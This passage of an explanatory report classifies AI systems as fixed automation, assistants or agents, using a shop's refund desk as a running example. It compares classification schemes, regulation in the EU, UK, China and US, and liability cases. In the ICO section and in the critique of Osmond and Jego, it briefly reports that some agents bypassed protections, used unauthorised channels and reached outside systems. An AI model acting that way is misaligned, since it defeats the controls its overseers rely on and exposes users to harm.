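6. **Add the profile.** Record the grades for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, with the approval setting and limits for each tool.

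| What decides the steps | Only recommends | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote every step and condition | Fixed automation | Fixed automation |
| People wrote the steps; a model supplies text or a value | AI assistant | Fixed automation with a model step |
| A model chooses the steps in a loop | AI assistant | AI agent, if it passes the goal test |

Under this procedure, the workflow that summarises complaints for staff is an AI assistant even though its steps are fixed, because a person decides what to do with the summary.

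Generality and long-term memory belong in a system's profile and don't affect its class. An agent that handles only refunds can still take steps nobody foresaw, and it would still choose its own steps if someone deleted its memory every evening.

### Mixed and undecided results

Mixed systems are common. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) reports that most of the company deployments observed were workflows with some agentic steps. The classification of a mixed system should label each part, for example "fixed automation for refunds under $50, AI agent for the rest".

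If a system's class depends on a setting, the evaluator should record the class under each setting and which setting is current, much as *ASTELD* records a range. For example, a coding tool might be recorded as "an assistant with approvals on, an agent with approvals off; approvals were on as of 1 March".

"Undecided" is also a valid result, but evaluators shouldn't use it to avoid a difficult judgement. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) is a scheme for classifying the systems that research papers describe. It has a category for papers that give too little detail, but coders may use it only when they can't infer any reasonable classification.

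When a classification is undecided, the classifier should record which step is unresolved and what evidence would settle it. Suppose a vendor won't say whether a model or written code chooses its product's next step. The buyer could submit unusual cases and compare the tool-call logs. If the product handles them by combining its tools in ways that no plausible rule would cover, a model is probably choosing. If the product always follows the same few sequences, the question remains open, because an agent can also be predictable.

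### Eight configurations classified

The table applies the procedure to eight configurations. The grades follow the wording of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, with "physical" taken to mean any direct change, including a payment. The grades are based on the assumptions that the trading program handles large sums and that the systems in the last two rows pass the goal test.

| System | What decides the steps | Recommends or acts | Class | Profile |
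|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund script | Written conditions | Acts | Fixed automation | A.1, E.3, GC.1, G.1 |
| Refund assistant | A model | Recommends | AI assistant | A.2, E.2, GC.2, G.2 |
| Refund agent | A model in a loop | Acts, up to $200 | AI agent | A.4, E.3, GC.3, G.2 |
| Spam filter that deletes mail | Written steps; a model supplies "spam" or "not spam" | Acts | Fixed automation with a model step | A.1, E.3, GC.1, G.1 |
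| Rule-based trading program | Written conditions | Acts | Fixed automation | A.1, E.4, GC.1, G.1 |
| Coding tool, approval of each action | A model in a loop | Recommends | AI assistant | A.2, E.3, GC.4, G.3 |
| Coding tool, no approvals | A model in a loop | Acts | AI agent | A.3, E.4, GC.4, G.3 |
| Browser agent | A model in a loop | Acts | AI agent | A.4, E.4, GC.4, G.3 |

The refund script and the spam filter have the same profile, although the script is a rule a programmer wrote and the filter is a learned model. None of the four dimensions records what decides the steps, so a profile can't replace the second step of the procedure.

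The spam filter counts as acting because it deletes messages without anyone reviewing them first. If it moved suspicious mail to a folder for 30 days, it would still be acting, but people could recover from its mistakes. If it only added a warning label, the table would classify it as an "AI assistant", though "recommends only" would be a clearer term for such a filter.

The trading program is not an agent, but it can lose far more money than the refund agent, so a system's class doesn't measure how dangerous it is. If the company added a learned model to predict prices but kept its written rules for when to trade, the program would become fixed automation with a model step.

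The coding tool's class changes with its approval setting. With approvals on, its proposed edits and commands are drafts, provided that the software blocks them until the developer agrees. But a developer who approves everything without reading it is in the same position as the clerk with sixty complaints an hour, so that deployment isn't "recommendation-only".

The browser agent is still an agent if it has to ask before paying, because it can submit forms and send messages without asking, and one tool that acts is enough to qualify.

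### Where the schemes disagree

All the schemes that set a threshold exclude the refund script and the spam filter, but they differ on several of the others. The next table compares the procedure with the four criteria of the 2025 index, Bent's entry test, and the definition of an autonomous agent in *ASTELD*.

| System | Procedure | Staufer and colleagues | Bent | *ASTELD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
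| Refund agent | Agent | No: too narrow | Doubtful: no memory between complaints | No: no persistent state |
| Rule-based trading program | Fixed automation | No: too narrow | Possibly, at the lowest level | No: no language model |
| Coding tool, approval of each action | Assistant | Yes, if the product can also run without approvals | Yes | Depends on how one reads "permits" |
| Coding tool, no approvals | Agent | Yes, if it can do general tasks | Yes | Yes |
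| Browser agent | Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it keeps state between sessions |

The refund agent is as hard to classify on memory as on generality. Bent requires state awareness to persist between interactions. The refund agent passes if each message counts as an interaction, because it remembers the customer's earlier replies, but it fails if each complaint counts as one.

Bent's scheme does not consider who wrote the steps, so it classifies the trading program differently. One of Bent's examples of threshold-level autonomy is an automated trading system that works within strict parameters and has predetermined fallback strategies. A rule-based program that tracks its holdings and carries out a sequence of trades comes close to that description.

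The disagreement over the coding tool is about whether to classify the product or its configuration. Staufer and colleagues list Claude Code as one product that ranges from level 1 to level 4, depending on its mode. At level 1 it would miss their autonomy threshold, but they include it because of what it can do in other modes. *ASTELD* requires a degree of autonomy that "permits action without per-step human approval". A tool with an "allow always" button meets this requirement if "permits" refers to the available settings, but not if it refers to the setting in use. Classifying the product makes sense for a public catalogue, but an organisation that needs to know what its own copy can do should classify the configuration.

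Other schemes have no threshold that excludes assistants. The seven agent types in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* include decision support systems, such as tools that inform physicians about possible next steps, and knowledge assistants that find and summarise information. The refund assistant would count as an agent under that framework. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* gives "automated workflow systems" as an example of agentic systems, which could include fixed automation as well.

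The schemes serve different purposes, so a majority vote among them would be meaningless. A classification that has to satisfy one scheme should name that scheme and the criterion that decided the result, for example "not an agent under the 2025 index, because it handles only refunds".

### Would two evaluators agree?

No published study appears to have measured how often independent evaluators agree on whether a system is fixed automation, an assistant or an agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which proposes a standard way to describe deployed agents, lists comparing independent classifications as future work.

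Staufer and colleagues report discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries in their index, or under 3%. But the second annotator reviewed an existing entry instead of starting from scratch, and many entries are plain facts such as a price or a place of incorporation. Staufer and colleagues don't report how often people agreed about which candidates met the four criteria.

The nearest direct evidence is Cihon and colleagues' code-based grading, where graders agreed much less about an agent's possible actions than overall. Three other studies measured agreement on related judgements using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

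- *DelegationBench* (2026) had three annotators read 156 scenarios and judge whether an AI agent should act, ask, request something or refuse. Alpha was 0.44 for the four options and 0.54 for the simpler question of whether to act at all.
- *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked 52 AI experts how much human involvement various work tasks require. Alpha was 0.51, even though extra reviews had already limited how far the ratings for each task could differ.
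- *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) sorted software developers' written answers into levels of the AI autonomy they would accept. Two researchers recoded the answers of 67 of the 448 participants, and alpha was 0.93.

People seem to agree well when they sort written statements into defined levels, but much less when they judge what a system should do or how much help a task needs. So evaluators would probably agree more about control flow, which they can read from code, than about goals, though nobody has tested this.

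An organisation can run its own small test by having two people separately classify the same few systems, then compare their answers at each step as well as the final class. Suppose both call a refund system an assistant, but one thinks its scheduled payments are drafts and the other hasn't noticed that it can make payments. Their labels match, but both are wrong if the payments go out at 5 pm unless a clerk cancels them.

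## What regulation attaches to the classification

Calling a system an "AI agent" triggers no duties under the EU's AI Act, which has no separate category for agents. The Act's duties depend mainly on what a system is for, so a refund agent and a recruitment agent can have very different obligations even if they share a model and a scaffold. The Chinese government and several data protection authorities have published definitions of agents, but few of those texts bind companies.

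### How the AI Act applies to an agent

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains which of the existing rules matter. For the refund agent, they apply as follows:

1. The refund agent is an AI system, because its language model infers how to respond to each complaint. The Commission says the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently do a wide range of tasks) are enough to cover agents.
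2. The Act's prohibitions apply. If the agent exploited elderly customers' confusion to talk them out of refunds, and this caused significant harm, it could break the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities.
3. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have applied to systems that interact with people or generate content. The refund agent writes to customers, who generally have a right to know that they are dealing with AI.
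4. Stricter requirements, such as logging and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and credit scoring but not refunds. These requirements start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The company that supplies the language model has separate duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated objects, the model and the system. A model can fall into the Act's "systemic risk" class because its training took more than 10^25 calculations, or because the Commission designates it. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it. Suppliers of models in this class must manage the models' risks, including those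 from agentic use. This is the closest the Act comes to attaching consequences to agency, and they fall on the model's supplier instead of the shop.

For the system itself, the class and the legal treatment often diverge:

| System | Class | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Refund script | Fixed automation | Not an AI system |
| Spam filter that deletes mail | Fixed automation with a model step | AI system, generally with no specific duties |
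| Refund agent | AI agent | AI system with transparency duties |
| Assistant that ranks job applicants | AI assistant | High-risk |
| Agent that screens applicants and emails rejections | AI agent | High-risk |

The provider of the assistant that ranks applicants will have far more duties than the provider of the refund agent. Although the assistant can't reject anyone, its advice can keep someone from getting a job.

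Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the outside actions it takes and whose rights they affect. In their example, a customer-service agent that processes refunds is subject to transparency and data protection duties. The same agent may become high-risk if a company integrates it into decisions about credit or insurance. They conclude that a provider should list the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people before considering its architecture. The one-page description form covers most of this, but a shop using it for legal purposes should also list affected people who never deal with the system, such as a courier whom the refund agent blames for a broken grinder.

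The duties can still be harder for an agent to meet. A high-risk system may need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", broadly a significant change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment. A recruitment agent that stores notes on past applicants might gradually start rejecting different people, even though nobody has released a new version. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

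### Do agents always qualify as AI systems?

In November 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission to clarify whether AI agents fall under the EU's AI Act. He warned that the Act's definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). His question followed what Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, called "preliminary observations" on the subject.

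The definition covers outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that influence physical or virtual environments. Because "such as" leaves the list open, a payment can count as an output even though it isn't listed. A tool call that sends $120 to a customer influences such an environment, so a system in which a learned model chooses the steps almost certainly qualifies.

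IBM and Amazon Web Services also use "agent" for rule-following programs, which infer nothing and so would usually fall outside the Act. The Commission says only that an agent will "typically" be an AI system, since people use the term for different kinds of software, and it still describes its views as preliminary.

The list of high-risk uses leaves a more serious gap, even once agents are classified as AI systems. A general-purpose browser agent might book travel and also sort job applications, which is a high-risk use. Its provider may never have intended it to sort applications, so the Act's strictest duties may not apply until a customer repurposes it.

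### What data protection authorities mean by "agent"

European bodies disagree about whether an agent needs a language model and whether agentic AI needs several agents. Darous compares their definitions:

- The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, describes AI agents as single systems that can perform certain tasks autonomously. It uses "agentic AI" for the co-ordination of several agents.
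- The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) defines an agent as software or a system that carries out tasks "with varying levels of sophistication and autonomy". Its "agentic AI" is narrower and requires a language model or other foundation model integrated with tools.
- Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, defines an AI agent as an AI system "that uses language models to achieve objectives". An agentic system, in its terms, can contain just one agent.
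- CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital policy, includes any program that relies on AI models to make decisions or carry out actions. It doesn't distinguish AI agents from agentic AI.

Darous, writing for the research lab of France's data protection authority, the CNIL, concludes that agentic properties seem to come from a system's ability to act and change the state of its environment, but doesn't propose an alternative definition. That criterion would exclude the refund assistant, which the AEPD's definition includes.

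The table applies the wording of each definition to versions of the refund desk. In one version, a decision tree learned from past complaints replaces the agent's language model and picks tools in a loop.

| System | ICO "agent" | ICO "agentic AI" | AEPD "AI agent" | EDPS "agentic AI" | CIANum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund script | Yes | No | No | No | Doubtful: no AI model, but the lowest of its five autonomy levels covers preset rules |
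| Refund assistant that looks up orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on whether a recommendation is a decision |
| Refund agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Refund agent run by a learned decision tree | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Refund, fraud and courier agents working together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the shop replaced the refund agent's language model with a decision tree, the agent would fall outside the AEPD's definition, even if it issued the same refunds to the same people. The EDPS's category requires several agents, so the shop could leave it by merging its three agents into one that holds all their permissions, even though the merged agent might well be riskier.

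These differences currently have little legal effect, because data protection law applies to any software that processes personal data. That includes the refund script if it uses a customer's name or card details. The wording of the definitions would matter much more if a regulator copied one of them into a binding rule.

### The ICO's enquiries and call for evidence

The ICO is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and in October 2026 it began collecting evidence about agents for the code. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO had also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. According to the ICO, agents in some reported cases had bypassed protections and used unauthorised channels, and some had reached outside systems such as Hugging Face. Richard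 Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance".

The ICO's call for evidence opened on 8 October and closed on 20 November. Its six themes include data security, automated decisions, and whether agents use personal data fairly and lawfully. The document is not binding, but the ICO will take the eventual code into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO has also committed to updating its guidance on automated decisions and profiling after a change in UK data law.

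*UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30 requests for evidence across the themes. Eight are about transparency, including how an organisation can show what an agent did and whose data it used. Others cover keeping users' data separate, tamper-evident logs that identify the agent behind each action, and what developers should tell businesses deploying their agents about who is responsible for the data.

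Most of these questions are about how an organisation has set up a system, so labelling the system wouldn't answer them. The shop with the refund agent would struggle to answer the question about logs because its agent and its clerks share a payment login, but it could separate the logins before the ICO settles on any definition.

### China's Implementation Opinions

China has made AI agents a separate policy category. On 8 May 2026, its internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry issued a set of Implementation Opinions on how agents should be developed and used. The Opinions define agents as intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). Sinocism's translation, which appears beside the Chinese text,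 lists the same five capabilities.

The Cyberspace Administration of China explained its reasons in its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). It said that agents' high autonomy and elevated permissions had brought risks such as privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The Opinions also promote agents, helping to carry out a national plan for over 70% of users to adopt agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027.

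The Opinions call for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision. At the refund desk, they might look like this:

| Kind of decision | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Reserved for the user | Raising the payment limit |
| Needs the user's authorisation | A refund over $200 |
| Left to the agent | A refund of up to $200 |

The examples are only guesses, because the Opinions don't specify which decisions belong in which group. The Opinions also require that users keep the final say over an agent's autonomous actions. This is easy to apply to a scheduled payment but hard once the payment has gone out. It is also unclear whether the "user" of a refund agent is the shop or the customer.

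The Opinions vary the level of control by sector and potential impact. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators decide where companies may use agents and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely mainly on self-assessment, reporting and rules set by platforms and industry bodies. So although China puts agents in a separate category, its approach resembles the EU's in that the use largely determines how strict the rules are.

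Sources disagree about whether the Opinions are binding. *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework* (Nair, 2026) describes them as one of two binding regulations that China activated on 15 July 2026, while *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (Xinhua, 2026) calls them "implementation guidelines". The text of the Opinions supports Xinhua's description, because it mostly directs officials to study, develop and improve things, and says that measures such as filing should follow existing laws and standards. The Opinions are best read as instructions to government that will shape later rules, although companies in sensitive sectors may be affected sooner.

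The same regulatory terms can also serve different aims. Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026) summarises law professor Larry Catá Backer's comparison of thirteen instruments issued since late 2024, which share words such as "autonomy" and "oversight". Backer argues that the EU uses these words to protect fundamental rights, while China uses them to pursue socialist modernisation co-ordinated by the party and state. A company that complies with one government's idea of "oversight" can't assume that it satisfies another's.

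### Definitions and standards in the United States

The US has no federal equivalent of China's Opinions. Nair reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, knew of no US government guidance specifically on agentic AI as of 6 July 2026. But Backer's comparison includes a Five Eyes advisory on adopting agentic AI. The US belongs to that intelligence alliance, so the Service may not have counted joint publications.

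The federal standards agency, NIST, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that covers agents only through a general definition of AI systems. In early 2026 NIST also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support work on agents' security, identity and ability to work together. Any resulting standards would be voluntary unless a law or contract made them compulsory.

The E-SIGN Act of 2000, a US law that gives legal force to electronic contracts, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that independently initiates an action, or responds to electronic records, without a person's review at the time. Nearly every state has a similar definition in its own law on electronic transactions.

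This definition covers the refund script and the refund agent, because both pay refunds without review, but not the assistant, because a clerk decides each case. It doesn't depend on language models, goals or planning. Its purpose is to make contracts valid when software helps form them, and it doesn't require anyone to log or supervise what the software does.

Across these jurisdictions, the texts that bind companies mostly leave AI agents undefined, and the texts that define them mostly don't bind companies.

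| Text | Binding on companies? | Definition of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | None; the definition of an AI system covers most agents |
| EU and UK data protection law | Yes | None |
| US E-SIGN Act | Yes | "Electronic agent", which includes scripts |
| EDPS, ICO and AEPD descriptions | No | Yes, but they differ |
| China's Implementation Opinions | Probably not directly | Yes |
| NIST's risk framework | No | None |

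### Are legal definitions both too broad and too narrow?

In *Mind the Gap*, a survey of eleven instruments, Osmond and Jego argue that legal definitions cover AI systems that pose none of the risks specific to agents, yet fail to govern the engineering decisions that make agents risky. The AI Act is the only statute in the survey. The other instruments include official guidance, an academic working paper and a press release from the Bank of Singapore, so the survey shows more about how institutions describe agents than about what the law requires.

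Besides treating autonomy as a scale, which they call a fallacy, Osmond and Jego find three recurring mistakes:

- Some definitions use human terms such as "reason" and "decide". Osmond and Jego think this directs regulators towards a system's supposed judgement instead of its code and permissions.
- Some define agentic AI by the number of agents. They point out that a single model in a loop can be highly agentic if it can run code and change a live database.
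- Some require learning or memory. Guidance from New South Wales, for example, says agents adapt "continuously through learning". In most deployed agents the model doesn't change during use, and "memory" is stored text that the scaffold adds to the model's input.

The objections to requiring multiple agents and to requiring learning are persuasive. The refund agent works alone and retains no information from a complaint after it ends, so it would fail both requirements, but it can still spend the day's entire refund budget.

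The objection to human terms is weaker. Osmond and Jego argue that an agent's instructions and tool permissions strictly bound its behaviour, so regulators needn't worry about what it "decides". Permissions can set strict limits if software enforces them, but a model may not follow its instructions. The cases behind the ICO's enquiries, in which agents reportedly bypassed protections, suggest that regulators need to examine behaviour as well as design. It is also difficult to describe agents without human terms, and Osmond and Jego's own definition, based on the documentation of six developers, describes a system "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions".

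The AI Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include a spam filter and a workflow that summarises complaints, neither of which is an agent. But a broad definition causes trouble only when heavy duties come with it, and the Act imposes no specific duties on most AI systems.

The Act is too narrow in one important respect. Its strictest duties depend on a system's purpose, so they can fail to cover a dangerous permission. The Act's definition isn't the cause of this gap. If the shop raised the refund agent's limit from $200 to $20,000, the agent could do a hundred times as much damage with each payment, but it wouldn't become high-risk because its purpose would still be to issue refunds.

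For high-risk uses, the law largely does address the engineering decisions that Osmond and Jego say it ignores. A recruitment agent, for example, will need logs, human oversight and cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues reason that the cybersecurity requirement must cover which tools an agent can use, and that the limits should be outside the language model, where the model can't override them.

Osmond and Jego also argue that the Act's roles of provider and deployer break down when a company takes someone else's model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a database. The distinction between model and system resolves much of this problem. The company that builds the agent and puts it into use under its own name is the system's provider, while the model's supplier keeps its own duties. The roles are less clear when a customer adds a tool to an agent it bought ready-made.

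### Should the law define agents at all?

Nannini and colleagues describe the AI Act's omission of agents as deliberate. Legislators wrote a technology-neutral definition so that they wouldn't have to update it whenever AI architectures changed. For example, a law written in 2022 for chatbots that only produce text might not have covered ChatGPT once it could use other applications, whereas the Act's definition of an AI system covers it both before and after that change.

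Neutrality makes the rules vague. A duty of "human oversight" doesn't specify whether a person must approve each of an agent's 20 tool calls, only the consequential ones, or none as long as someone can stop the run. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details, but in a report cited by Nannini and colleagues, The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the standards under development "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

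A separate legal category for agents would let legislators address problems that other AI systems rarely cause. For instance, when an agent places an order, the seller needs to know whom it represents and what it is allowed to buy. China's Opinions propose exploring registration platforms where agents would have digital identities and declare their capabilities. Such a scheme makes little sense for spam filters or medical scanners, so it needs to define which systems must register.

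Companies can design products to avoid a narrow legal definition of an agent, while a broad definition would extend any registration requirement to scripts and thermostats. Regulators could decide doubtful cases individually, but this would make the law less predictable.

Legislators could instead attach duties to particular permissions, such as permission to pay third parties unattended. Anyone running software with that permission, whether a script or an agent, might have to log each payment, set a daily limit and name someone who can stop the software. The refund agent's new $20,000 limit could trigger stricter duties. An inspector could check the settings without deciding whether the software plans or pursues goals. This approach has some support in the work of Osmond and Jego, who want regulators to examine which functions a developer lets a model call, and in the list of actions that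 Nannini and colleagues recommend.

Legal duties based on a system's permissions would miss systems that cause harm through advice. An assistant that ranks job applicants has no permission to reject anyone, but a recruiter who reads only the top ten applications never sees the rest. The AI Act covers this assistant because the Act's duties depend on what a system is used for. Permissions also change quickly, so under permission-based rules a company could acquire a new legal duty when an employee clicks "always allow".

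The strongest arrangement would combine duties based on use, for systems that influence important decisions about people, with duties based on permissions, for systems that can pay, delete or send things unattended. These duties would cover most worries about agents without requiring a court to decide what an agent is. The case for a legal definition is strongest for identity rules, but even there a legislature could follow the E-SIGN Act and ask only whether software deals with others without a person's review.

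## Who is liable when a script, an assistant or an agent causes harm

In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for a principal with the principal's authority. The refund clerk is an agent in this sense when paying a customer from the shop's account, but the refund agent isn't. Under the standard US definition, cited in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), both sides must agree to the relationship. Software can't legally agree to anything, own property or pay damages. Liability for what an AI agent does has to fall on a recognised legal person, such as its user, its developer or the company that deployed it (Solicitors Journal, *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*).

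### What scholars borrow from agency law

Agency law covers situations where someone hands over a task and can't watch every step. Its rules on authority are the easiest to apply to software. If the shop tells its clerk to pay refunds of up to $200, the clerk has actual authority for those payments. If the clerk promises a customer $500, the promise may still bind the shop under the rule of apparent authority, which applies if the shop led the customer to believe the clerk could make that promise. A court applying this rule to the refund agent would look at what the shop showed its customers, such as a chat window headed "Refund decisions". The $200 limit in the agent's settings would matter less, because customers can't see it.

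Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* raises similar questions about agents that consumers use to deal with businesses. The answers probably depend on what the consumer delegated, whether the set-up gave the business reason to rely on the agent, and which confirmations the agent had to obtain. If the agent clicks "I accept" on a business's terms, it is doubtful whether the consumer had notice of them. The law firm regards these questions as unsettled.

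A human agent also owes the principal loyalty, a duty that is harder to transfer to an AI agent. Raji and Bashir summarise three problems that Kolt identifies. A duty to disclose important facts is hard to apply to an AI agent because it is difficult to establish what the agent knows or ought to know. The limits of its discretion may be unclear, and it may not act in the principal's best interests. Kolt adds that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on software that operates at superhuman speed and scale. The shop can fire and sue a clerk who takes bribes from customers. It can switch off the refund agent, but it can't recover money from it.

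Delegation raises the same difficulty. A human agent who passes work to a subagent generally remains responsible to the principal for how the subagent does it. But if an AI refund agent passes a case to a fraud-checking agent that makes a mistake, the shop has to pursue whichever company supplied or ran the faulty part.

Whether courts treat an AI agent as an employee or a tool matters most when nobody at the shop was careless. An employer generally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however well it supervised them. If courts treated AI agents like employees, the shop would be liable for the refund agent's wrongs on the same basis. If they treat the agent as a tool, a customer who sues for negligence has to show that the shop chose, configured or supervised it badly.

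Raji and Bashir review a proposal to amend agency law to recognise computer programs as agents. This could clarify when a program's acts bind its principal, but the program would still have no money to pay damages. They also point out that this debate relies heavily on common law, the tradition of England and the US, and leaves out civil law and other legal systems.

### Contracts that no person reviews

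US law settled long ago that software can form a contract for the person who uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Its definition of an "electronic agent" is much like the one in the federal E-SIGN Act. Under UETA, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person, or with another electronic agent even if no person knew what the agents were doing.

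If a shop's script orders 50 coffee grinders whenever stock falls below ten, each order binds the shop. So does an order for 50 grinders placed by an AI agent that compares suppliers and picks one. The official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) describe an electronic agent as a tool and hold whoever uses a tool responsible for the results. The comments also address the possibility of programs that act autonomously, and leave courts to decide how the definition of an electronic agent should apply to them.

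UETA lets a customer undo an order made by mistake, such as by typing 10 instead of 1, if the website gave no chance to correct the error and the customer acts promptly and returns the goods unused. The rule protects the individual, so it doesn't help a shop whose own program orders too much.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under an optional provision, the other party can't rely on an action if the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

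If the shop's purchasing agent agreed to pay $12,000 for a $120 grinder, the supplier should notice the mistake, so it couldn't enforce the price under that provision. If the agent agreed to pay $135, the supplier would have no reason to suspect a mistake, and the shop would probably have to pay. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

Neither text depends on whether the program is a script or an agent. The difference could still affect what the shop "could reasonably have expected", because the shop can read a script's rule and predict every order, which it can't do with a model running in a loop.

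### Whose knowledge counts?

Some rules of contract law depend on what a party knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to apply such a rule to trades that no person had seen.

In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut its pricing program off from outside market data, and most of the offers to trade ether for bitcoin disappeared. A program run by B2C2, a trading company, had too little data to set a price, so it used its fallback and offered ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software automatically bought at that price for customers whose borrowed positions it was closing. Quoine's staff discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

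Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a fundamental mistake and B2C2 had known it. Only programs had been involved in the trades, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked to the programmer of B2C2's program because the program was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. They asked whether he had set the price knowing that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and intending to profit from that mistake. He had chosen 10 bitcoin to protect B2C2 from trading without enough data, so the trades stood and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

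One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach works for fixed automation because someone wrote the rule that set the price. If a language model had chosen the price during the trade, nobody at B2C2 would have had any belief about that offer. A court could ask what the person who wrote the agent's instructions knew, but it could infer little about a particular price from an instruction such as "trade profitably". It could also examine the agent's log, but if the log contained the words "the buyer seems to be making an error", the court would have to decide whether generated text counts as the company's knowledge.

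Mance's test is easier to apply to an AI agent because it doesn't require a programmer who foresaw the situation. But it creates uncertainty, since a company might have to give up a profitable trade that its staff neither planned nor noticed. *Quoine* doesn't settle which test should apply to a program that chooses its own steps, and courts outside Singapore don't have to follow it.

### Wrong advice

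A system can create liability even if it only produces text for someone to read. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that said the discount wasn't available after travel. The airline refused his claim.

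Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

The tribunal in the Air Canada chatbot case relied on negligent misrepresentation, although Agent Liability's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*, an unsigned online guide, treats the case as an application of agency and contract principles. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, so the decision doesn't make companies liable for every wrong answer. The decision also doesn't bind other courts, because it came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

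A German court took a similar view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and rejected the argument that users can check the answers for themselves. Both rulings suggest that a company can't avoid liability just by showing that its system gave advice and left the decision to the customer.

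The refund assistant is different because it advises the clerk. A customer who loses a refund because of bad advice would complain about the shop's decision, and the shop couldn't defend itself by saying that its clerk had followed a recommendation. Whether the shop could recover anything from the assistant's vendor would depend mainly on their contract. An article in Lawfare argues against placing all the blame on developers in such cases. Liability can encourage a doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate to use the tool carefully.

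### When a vendor is the employer's agent

In *Mobley v Workday*, the "agent" is a company, Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. Derek Mobley sued Workday after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used the software, alleging race, age and disability discrimination. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied.

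US employment discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. Workday argued that it was neither. In July 2024 a federal court in California let a discrimination claim against Workday proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. The court distinguished software that takes part in a decision from software that applies the employer's own criteria by rote.

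In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Both rulings only allowed Mobley to pursue the claims, and neither found that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

The court's distinction resembles the control-flow test but draws the line elsewhere. A tool that scores applicants with a learned model and hides those with the lowest scores runs fixed steps, so it isn't an AI agent. Its vendor could still be the employer's agent, because the vendor's model supplies the judgement. An employer that wrote its own filter, such as "reject anyone without a driving licence", would have delegated much less. The case also shows that a vendor can't rely on the label "assistant" if employers leave the decision to its product, much as SCHUFA couldn't rely on calling its score an input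 to the bank's decision.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) explicitly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software on its own was a product.

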